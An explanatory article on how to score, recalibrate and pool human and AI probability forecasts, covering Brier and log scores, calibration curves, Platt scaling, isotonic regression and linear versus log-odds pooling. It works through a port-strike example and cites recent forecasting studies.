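# Combining Human and AI Probability Forecasts That Are Calibrated Differently

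## Forecasts, scores and the idea of combining them

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely an event is. Combining forecasts means turning several such numbers for the same event into one. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s, at first for panels of human experts. It now also includes forecasts from AI systems, which produce probabilities cheaply and on almost any question.

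Suppose an importer wants to know whether dock workers at a certain port will strike before the end of the month. A crowd of forecasters on a public website puts the chance at 80%. An AI system with access to the same week's news gives 60%. Rerouting the cargo now costs $70,000, and a strike would cost $100,000 if the cargo were still on its way to that port, so rerouting saves money on average only if the chance of a strike is above 70%. The importer should reroute if it uses the crowd's forecast and wait if it uses the AI system's. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, at which rerouting and waiting have the same expected cost. Other reasonable ways of combining them can give a probability above or below 70%.

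Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published human and AI forecasts side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The probabilities come from experts, an online forecasting community and three AI forecasting companies, and the group warns that dates and coverage differ between these sources. For the six events in its expert survey, it gives both a median and a "calibrated" expert forecast.

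### Questions and scores

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event question by its resolution criterion, which settles what counts as Yes, and its resolution date. The forecaster may use only information available before the forecast. If the crowd reads the criterion as including one-day walkouts and the AI system's forecast assumes they don't count as strikes, forecasts of 80% and 60% may reflect no disagreement about what will happen at the port.

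Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

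| Forecast | Brier, strike | Brier, no strike | Log, strike | Log, no strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| AI system, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

If the strike happens, the crowd scores better on both rules, and if it does not, the AI system does. One question is very little evidence of which is the better forecaster. Over many questions with these same two forecasts, the crowd does better on the Brier score if more than 70% of the events happen. On the log score the threshold is just under 71%, because that rule penalizes an 80% forecast relatively more when the event does not happen.

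Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster put on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. The Brier score is proper because its expected value is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the event's true chance and f is the forecast. The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when f equals p.

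The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score can fall without limit. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. This is one reason Metaculus only accepts yes/no forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Published results often use rescaled versions of these scores. Metaculus' Baseline score shifts and stretches the log score so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. An 80% forecast then scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect to score +28 by reporting 80%, +21 by reporting 90% and −34 by reporting 99%. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If the crowd and the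 AI system were the only forecasters on the strike question, the crowd's Peer score would be +29 if a strike happened and −69 if it did not.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, rescales the Brier score into the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, the same index a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that did not. The index, which the paper describes as proper, is proper only over many questions. On a single question it equals 1 minus the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% would do best to say 100%.

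### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an analyst groups a forecaster's past forecasts by stated probability (all those between 75% and 85%, say) and counts how often the events in each group happened. Plotting observed frequency against stated probability gives the calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If only 65 in 100 of the events given 80% happened, the curve is below the diagonal at 80%, and someone who knows this record should read the forecaster's next 80% as closer to 65%. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, below it at the high end and above it at the low end.

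Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so nobody can tell from the importer's question alone whether the crowd's 80% was calibrated. Judging calibration also takes a long record. Of 20 events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 80%, 16 should happen on average, but the count will fall outside the range 14 to 18 about one time in six.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarizes a 2026 analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched the observed rates, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. It is therefore generally reasonable to take a crowd's 80% at face value, but less safe in those areas.

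Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. For example, suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 labour disputes, 35 of which end in a strike. The first knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of strikes, and says 35% every time. The second can tell tense disputes from calm ones. She says 80% for 25 disputes, of which 20 end in strikes, and 20% for the other 75, of which 15 do. The third sorts the disputes into the same two groups but is overconfident, and says 95% and 5%.

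| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.228 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.068 | 0.160 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.183 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide about a particular port, because he lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. Meteorologists have long split the Brier score into the score of the base rate (here 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.228), plus miscalibration, minus resolution. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast for a group of events and how often those events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate.

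The overconfident forecaster comfortably beats the base rate even though his probabilities are wrong. His fault is also easier to correct, because anyone with his record can replace each 95% with 80% and each 5% with 20%. His forecasts are then as good as those of the woman who sorts disputes the same way. No such correction can help the man who always says 35%, because he gives every dispute the same probability. The worse calibrated of two sources may therefore still have the better information.

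### Log-odds

Many methods for correcting and combining forecasts use log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
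| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The scale is symmetric around 50% and stretches towards both ends. Moving from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while moving from 1% to 10% is a step of 2.40, even though it covers one percentage point less.

The stretching matches how evidence changes probabilities. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of an event by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. On the log-odds scale, the evidence adds the same amount wherever the forecaster started. Moving from the AI system's 60% to the crowd's 80% raises the odds from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7, or 0.98 in log-odds. Evidence that strong, such as a leaked ballot result, would move a forecaster already at 99% only to 99.6%.

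### Where the numbers come from

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people state probabilities for carefully worded questions and receive scores when the questions resolve. Its main forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight and leaves out bots by default. Since 2024 Metaculus has also run tournaments for bots, which are automated forecasting systems built on language models. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions.

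In a prediction market, participants use real or virtual money to trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if a strike happens sells for 80 cents, the price amounts to a forecast of about 80%.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI forecasting on events that have not happened yet, with human forecasters for comparison. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it to release 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and templates generate the others from data series, such as the question of whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast by its distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, so a system that stays close to the crowd scores well.

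The "crowd" in the importer's case could be one of several kinds of forecast, which change in different ways. A median is unaffected by how extreme the outliers are, but it can jump when the membership changes. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, though nobody has learned anything about the event. A market price moves when someone is willing to bet money at a different price.

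Some human panels consist of people with proven accuracy. Superforecasters are people researchers selected for consistently strong results in forecasting tournaments. In recent studies the word usually refers to a panel's combined forecast, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so "superforecaster-level" describes a group's accuracy more often than an individual's. Metaculus has an equivalent group, the Pro Forecasters, or Pros. According to Metaculus, each Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, the median Pro has over 900, and all have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform.

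The simplest AI forecast is a single answer from one language model. Models generate text partly at random, so the same question can bring 55% on one run and 65% on the next. A bot usually averages many runs or several models to reduce this noise, and adds a news search. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that the machinery around the model improves accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. It would therefore help the importer to know whether the 60% came from a single answer or from a fuller system.

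The best AI systems now score about as well as top human forecasters, so the importer should consider both the human and the AI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

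## When the same number means different things from a person and a model

Averaging the crowd's 80% and the AI system's 60% probabilities of a strike only makes sense if 60% from the AI system means what 60% from the crowd would mean. People who call two forecasts "not commensurable" can have any of four problems in mind. The sources may be calibrated differently. They may have different information, which is not a defect in either. They may have understood the question differently. Or the numbers may be of different kinds, such as a market price and a single answer from a language model. Recalibration, which corrects a source's probabilities with a curve learned from its past forecasts and their outcomes, only fixes differences in calibration.

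### Four explanations for a 20-point gap

Suppose the importer has a few hundred old forecasts from each source. The crowd's forecasts matched the observed frequencies, but 75% of the events that the AI system put at about 60% happened. The importer should then read the AI system's 60% as 75%, so the two sources hardly disagree about the strike. The importer can check for this difference in calibration by drawing a separate calibration curve for each source, ideally on the same questions.

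Now suppose that both sources are perfectly calibrated. In half of all disputes like this one, the union's members have voted to strike. Strikes follow in 80% of those disputes and 40% of the others. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the vote should say 60%, and one who knows that the members voted to strike should say 80%. If this explains the gap, the importer should use the crowd's 80%, because the crowd knows the result of the vote as well as everything the AI system knows. Recalibration that moved the AI system's forecasts away from 60% would make them worse.

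To check whether the crowd and the AI system have different information, the importer can take all past questions on which the AI system gave about 60% and split them by the crowd's forecast. If the events happened more often where the crowd's forecast was higher, the crowd had information that the AI system lacked. The importer can swap the two sources to test whether the AI system had information that the crowd lacked.

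The most obvious difference is access to news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs on live prediction-market questions, with and without news search. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

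Two sources that read a question differently can also disagree without either being wrong. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. A standard bet on a football match settles on the score after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that goes to penalties counts as a draw even though one team advances. The agents' consensus gave Germany 75% in a match that went to penalties. A fan who gives Germany 75% to go through is forecasting a different event, which can happen without a 90-minute win. In the importer's case, one-day walkouts are one source of ambiguity, and another may be whether "the end of the month" includes the last day.

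The simplest test is to give both sources the full resolution criterion and ask again. Another is to ask the AI system for the probability of the opposite event, since the two answers should add up to 100% but often don't. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for GPT-5.1 with web search. The mean squared error of the sums was 0.047, a typical miss of about 22 percentage points. A 20-point gap between the AI system and the crowd may therefore come from the wording of the question. Recalibration can make the inconsistency worse. If a model gives 60% to a strike and 60% to no strike, multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 turns both into 67% and raises the total from 120% to 134%. When Yuan and colleagues applied that multiplier, the error in the sums rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

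Some numbers need converting before anyone compares them. Bookmakers' odds on the World Cup matches implied probabilities that added up to about 105% on average, because bookmakers keep a margin. Ding and colleagues removed that margin before scoring the odds as forecasts. Prediction market prices can also differ from what traders believe. Traders pay fees and tie up their money until the question resolves, so a contract can stay at 95 cents even if most of them think the event is almost certain.

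A forecast from a single model run is also less reliable than an average of many runs. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran his system five times on one question. The searches found different evidence, and the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the importer's 60% came from one run on a question like that, the next run could easily have given 40% or 80%. In the test by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. The range of forecasts a system allows also matters. Murphy's system doesn't submit forecasts below 2% or above 98%, so 98% from it means "98% or more".

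### Do language models hedge towards 50%?

Alur and colleagues argue that language models are too cautious, often forecasting something like 60% where 85% would be right, and 95% where the outcome is certain. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behavior.

They give two examples from o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the following month. The model started at 62%, listed some risks and settled on 60%. The index rose, but by the model's own figures it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was reasonable. The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated from the record's 14-year survival that the record had a better than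 99% chance of lasting any given week, then gave 97%, explicitly to hedge against unlikely events. This looks more like excessive caution, although the month included the Paris Olympics.

The effect of a correction is better evidence of hedging than the examples. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of their system's forecasts by 1.73 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, and the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This correction moves forecasts away from 50%, so it improved the score only because they had been too close to 50%. But each forecast was an average of ten runs, and averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so we can't tell from this result how much any one run hedges.

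Research from 2026 doesn't support a general rule. Yuan and colleagues, some of whom work in the same lab, applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, and the Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. These were single runs, which may explain part of the difference. Some runs give 80% because of random variation, so events that single runs put at 80% happen less often than that. This makes single forecasts look overconfident, and averaging several runs removes much of the noise.

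Some studies find that language models are overconfident. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested panels of language-model agents on 250 questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. The forecasts were too high when they leaned towards Yes and better calibrated otherwise. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.4, was overconfident on yes/no predictions about science.

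Sports results are more ambiguous. All four World Cup agents were underconfident, in that their top picks won more often than the stated probabilities implied. But teams that the betting market put at about 62% won 78% of the time, so any forecaster who stayed close to the market would have looked too cautious in that tournament. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which averages forecasts from seven model versions, found no consistent bias in either direction.

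Question difficulty also matters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how sure models were of their answers to test questions, rather than their forecasts of events. The models were overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on some easy ones. On one easy set, they reported 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no news search. The four Claude models made similar, hedged forecasts, and the newer versions were no more accurate than the older ones. On recent questions, miscalibration accounted for only 0.012 of Opus's Brier score of 0.193, and the rest came from information the models lacked. Recalibration could therefore have improved the score by about 6% at most.

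Changes in training might explain why some newer models are overconfident. Reasoning models learn partly from automatic rewards for correct answers, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a reward for being right or wrong gives a confident mistake the same score as a cautious one. Calibration can then get worse while accuracy improves. None of the forecasting tests above isolates the effect of training, so this explanation is still a guess. The importer can't assume that an AI system's 60% is too close to 50%, because that depends on the system and the type of question.

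### Platt scaling

The most common method of recalibration is Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt. The importer collects the AI system's forecasts on questions that have resolved, converts each one to log-odds, and fits a straight line:

corrected log-odds = slope × original log-odds + constant

Logistic regression fits the line by finding the slope and constant that make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. To correct a new forecast, the importer converts it to log-odds, applies the line and converts the result back to a probability. With a slope of 1.73 and a constant of zero, the AI system's 60% has log-odds of 0.41, which the line changes to 0.70, or a probability of 67%.

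A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50% and suits a source that hedges. A slope below 1 moves them towards 50%. The constant shifts every forecast towards Yes or towards No, which helps if a source overrates the chance that things will happen. The slope of 1.73 is the square root of 3, a value from theoretical work on pooling forecasts. Other slopes and constants give very different results:

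| Slope and constant | Where they come from | 20% becomes | 60% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 and 0 | Alur and colleagues, set in advance | 8% | 67% | 98% |
| 2.27 and 0 | Alur and colleagues, best on the test questions | 4% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.56 and −0.51 | Li, Tao and colleagues, Polymarket questions | 22% | 43% | 67% |
| 0.38 and −0.41 | Li, Tao and colleagues, FutureX questions | 28% | 44% | 60% |

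An importer who relied on the AI system alone would reroute the cargo if the forecast were corrected to 72%, but would wait under the other three corrections. Moving a forecast from 60% to 67% improves the Brier score on average only if events that the system puts at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of a source's forecasts. If the AI system gives a strike a higher probability at one port than at another, it still will after the correction, so the correction can't make it better at predicting which port is more likely to have a strike. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models that had no special training by 0.077 to 0.102, a large improvement. But it changed the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above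 a randomly chosen negative one by at most 0.003.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an extreme example of a badly calibrated source that still ranks events better than chance. A model estimated its own chances of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 10% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Still, if you picked one settled and one unsettled conjecture at random, there was a 71% chance that the model had given the settled one the higher estimate.

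### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that a straight line in log-odds can describe the source's error. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never get a lower corrected probability. To apply isotonic regression, the importer sorts the past forecasts from lowest to highest and records each outcome as 1 or 0. Wherever a lower forecast has a higher frequency than the next one up, the importer merges the two and gives both their average, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall.

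Suppose there are eight past forecasts:

| Forecast | 20% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The event forecast at 30% happened and those at 40% and 55% did not, so these three forecasts merge into a step at one in three. The forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% merge into a step at two in three, so the AI system's 60% again becomes 67%, this time by coincidence. With so little data, the steps at the ends are too extreme. Any future 90% becomes 100%, and a single event that doesn't happen after a 100% forecast makes the log score infinitely bad.

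The advantage of isotonic regression is that it can correct errors that occur on only one side. Li, Tao and colleagues had this problem, since their forecasts were mainly too high on the Yes side. A straight line could correct these only by also distorting the lower forecasts, which were nearly right. Instead of either method, they used a simple rule that moves forecasts above 30% halfway towards 30%, so 60% becomes 45%, and forecasts below 30% a fifth of the way. They chose the rule using the Polymarket questions. On the FutureX questions it scored 0.2006, against 0.2069 for Platt scaling fitted on the Polymarket questions and 0.2212 with no correction.

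### How many resolved questions each method needs

A slope fitted to a small number of questions is a poor estimate. If a perfectly calibrated system gave either 80% or 20% on each of 100 unrelated questions, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.18, so the fitted slope could easily fall anywhere between 0.65 and 1.35 when the true slope is 1. If the forecasts were all 60% or 40%, the standard error would be about 0.5, and the fitted slope would be nearly useless. In practice, it takes a few hundred questions to tell a mild bias from none.

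Isotonic regression needs more questions, because it estimates a separate frequency for each step. Estimating one frequency to within 5 points takes roughly 60 to 100 questions, so a fit with ten steps needs close to 1,000. A common rule of thumb in machine learning is likewise to prefer Platt scaling when there are fewer than about 1,000 outcomes. With thousands of questions, the choice hardly matters. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares the methods on 4,974 questions, always fitting on earlier questions and testing on later ones. The Brier score was 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic regression.

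Separate corrections for politics, sport and economics would be more accurate in principle, but each would be fitted on fewer questions. The same paper therefore mixes a category's own slope and constant with those fitted on all questions, giving the category's own values a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions. With 50 questions on labour disputes, the importer would weight the values fitted on disputes and the general ones equally. With 200, the dispute values would get 80% of the weight. Murphy uses a similar approach, with one slope for all questions and a small adjustment for each source of questions, because his system was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from the database DBnomics.

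### When the model changes

A correction fitted to one model's record may be wrong for another model. Murphy found small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the search tool or the number of runs can also alter the calibration curve, even if the model stays the same. The provider may not announce such changes, so recording the version and settings with each forecast is useful.

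Building a new record takes time because questions take weeks or months to resolve. Running the new model on old questions is faster but can give misleading results, because its training data may contain the answers or its searches may find them. Alur and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, seemed to beat the market price on 1,610 questions, with a Brier score of 0.1076 against 0.1106. But 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, which affected 57% of the questions. A slope fitted to those forecasts would probably be too steep, because a model with partial access to the answers is right more often than its stated probabilities imply.

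A reasonable compromise is to treat the new version as a new category. The importer would start with the old version's slope and constant and shift toward the new version's own values as its questions resolve.

### A fixed slope compared with fitted curves

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on the 498 ForecastBench questions. They set the slope in advance for some corrections and fitted the others to data. The data were either an older set of forecasting questions from a different study or the benchmark itself, in which case they corrected each question using a fit to all the others. The table gives the Brier scores. With no correction, the score was 0.1140.

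| Correction | Set in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The slope of 1.73, which required no data, was almost as good as the one fitted on the benchmark's own questions. When fitted on other data, Platt scaling brought only about half the improvement and isotonic regression almost none. Isotonic regression was flexible enough to fit peculiarities of the older questions that didn't carry over.

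Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60% and 80% and between 20% and 40%, which have room to move and are usually on the right side of 50%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.00002. Forecasts on the wrong side of 50% get worse when they move further from it. If there is no strike, moving the AI system's forecast from 60% to 67% worsens its Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45.

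This suggests that someone with little relevant data should prefer a fixed correction to a curve fitted on different questions. But the fixed correction worked here because the forecasts were too close to 50%. The same slope made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, and it would have been badly wrong for the forecasts that Li, Tao and colleagues studied. I would therefore check a fixed slope against the system's past forecasts, even if the record is short. Fifty resolved questions won't give a precise slope, but they can show that the system is badly overconfident.

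### Recalibrating the human forecasts

Human forecasts can be miscalibrated too, so correcting only the AI system's would be unfair. The correction changes the ranking in the AIA report, where the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on the 498 questions, better than the AI system's 0.1140 before the correction but worse than its 0.1076 after it.

Alur and colleagues agree that a fair comparison arguably requires correcting both sets of forecasts. They found that the superforecasters' forecasts also improved with a slope above 1, and that the best slope was 1.72, close to the 1.73 they used for the AI system. With both corrected, the AI system still scored better, even though only the superforecasters' slope was the best in hindsight. But the difference between the superforecasters' original score and the AI system's corrected score was not statistically significant.

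The superforecasters' number is the median of about eight people's forecasts, and pooled forecasts are often too close to 50% even when the individual ones are not. The superforecasters' gain therefore doesn't show that each of them hedges.

The importer's average depends on which forecasts it corrects. The original forecasts average 70%, exactly the threshold for rerouting. If the importer stretches only the AI system's forecast, the average of 80% and 67% is 73%. Stretching the crowd's 80% by 1.72 as well raises it to 92% and the average to 79%. But a slope that suits a panel of superforecasters may not suit a public crowd. The analysis of a million questions and contracts mentioned earlier found that crowd forecasts generally matched the observed rates, which is a reason to leave the 80% alone.

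If the 80% is a market price, the right correction may depend on the subject and how close the contract is to expiry. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits a slope and constant to prediction-market prices, just as Platt scaling does for a model. A slope above 1 means that prices are squeezed towards 50%, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. In sports markets, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that the slope moved sharply away from 1 as contracts neared expiry, in all three leagues it covered. One curve fitted to prices from all stages of a market would be wrong for many of them.

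The importer should also check whether the forecast has already been corrected. Bright Line Watch's "calibrated" expert forecasts already include a correction, and the AIA system applies its slope before it outputs a forecast. Slopes multiply, so applying a slope of 1.73 twice is the same as applying a slope of about 3. That turns an original 60% into 77%, while a single correction would give 67%.

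## Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

After any corrections, the importer still needs a rule that turns two forecasts into one. The two standard rules are the linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probabilities, and the log pool, which is a weighted average of the log-odds turned back into a probability. With a weight of w on the crowd's forecast p₁ and 1 − w on the AI system's forecast p₂, the formulas are

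linear pool: p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

log pool: ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + (1 − w)·ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

With equal weights, the linear pool of 80% and 60% is 70%. For the log pool, the importer averages log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41 to get 0.90, which is a probability of 71%. Multiplying the odds, 4 and 1.5, and taking the square root gives the same result, 2.45 to 1, so some writers call this rule the geometric mean of odds. At 71% the importer should reroute the cargo, but the expected saving is only about $1,000 on a $70,000 decision, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

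The rules differ more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the question is instead whether the port will shut completely for a year, and one source gives 0.1% and the other 5%.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% and 5% | 2.55% | 0.72% |
| 0.01% and 5% | 2.505% | 0.23% |

With equal weights, the two pools differ by at most about 2 percentage points when both forecasts are between 20% and 80%. For the year-long closure, the linear pool's probability is three and a half times the log pool's, and any expected loss the importer calculates from it is larger by the same factor. When the lower forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the log pool falls by two thirds, but the linear pool barely changes because the 5% forecast supplies nearly all of the sum.

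The two rules fit different ideas of why the sources disagree. If one source is right and the importer has no idea which, the chance of a closure is half of 0.1% plus half of 5%, which is the linear pool. The log pool fits better when each source has weighed the evidence with some error. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes it as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence. Evidence that moves a forecast from 5% to 0.1% produces a large change in log-odds, and the log pool keeps half of that change.

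### The linear pool

The linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the average of its sources' Brier scores. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), some algebra gives

(p − y)² = w(p₁ − y)² + (1 − w)(p₂ − y)² − w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)²

The first two terms on the right are the sources' weighted average score. The last term can only lower the total, and it grows with the square of the disagreement between the sources. In the strike example, it is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If the strike happens, the crowd scores 0.04 and the AI system 0.16, for an average of 0.10, while the pool scores 0.09. If it doesn't, the sources average 0.50 and the pool scores 0.49.

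This guarantee compares the pool with the average source, not the better one. If there is no strike, the AI system's 0.36 is much better than the pool's 0.49. Over a long record, an equal-weight linear pool beats both sources only if the gap between their Brier scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the crowd and the AI system typically differ by 20 points, that gap must be less than 0.02. If they typically differ by 10 points, it must be less than 0.005. Averaging a good source with a worse one that nearly always agrees with it is therefore unlikely to improve on the good source alone.

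The linear pool also preserves marginal probabilities, so splitting an outcome into parts doesn't change the answer. For example, if a question counts both a full strike and a one-day walkout as strikes, pooling the forecasts for each and adding the results gives the same probability as pooling the forecasts for any strike.

| | Full strike | One-day walkout | No strike | Any strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
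| Crowd | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| AI system | 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Linear pool | 35% | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| Log pool | 29% | 37% | 34% | 66% |

With several outcomes, the log pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The linear pool gives 70% for any strike whether or not the importer splits the question. The log pool gives 71% for the yes/no question and 66% after the split, so the importer would reroute in the first case and wait in the second. The log pool can also change a probability that both forecasts agree on. If the crowd gave three outcomes 60%, 20% and 20% and the AI system gave them 20%, 60% and 20%, both would put the third outcome, "no strike", at 20%, but the log pool would put it at 22%.

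McConway proved in 1981 that the linear pool is the only rule that always respects marginals when there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, neither is split into finer ones, so the requirement doesn't rule out the log pool.

### Medians and trimmed means

A linear pool is sensitive to a single bad forecast. Suppose a bot runs five times on the strike question and gives 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 5%, where the last run misread the question and answered for "no strike". The mean is 58% and the median is 70%. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is 68%. The log pool does worst here, at 54%, because 5% is even further from the others in log-odds than in probability.

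With an odd number of forecasts, the median also gives the same result whether the importer takes it in probabilities or in log-odds. But if the 5% came from the only run that found the announcement of a settlement, the median and the trimmed mean would both discard the best information in the set.

The median of two forecasts is conventionally their average, so it is the same as the linear pool. The importer can therefore use a median to summarize many people or many runs within each source, but not to combine the crowd's forecast with the AI system's.

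### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. They add that the average lacks sharpness, meaning that its forecasts stay too close to the base rate. A careful importer who calibrates both sources before averaging them will therefore still get a miscalibrated forecast if the two differ.

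In the union vote example from the previous section, the crowd knows the result of the vote and gives 80% after a vote to strike and 40% otherwise. The AI system doesn't know the result and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their linear pool gives 70% after a vote to strike and 50% otherwise, but strikes happen 80% and 40% of the time in those cases, so the pool's forecasts are too close to 60%.

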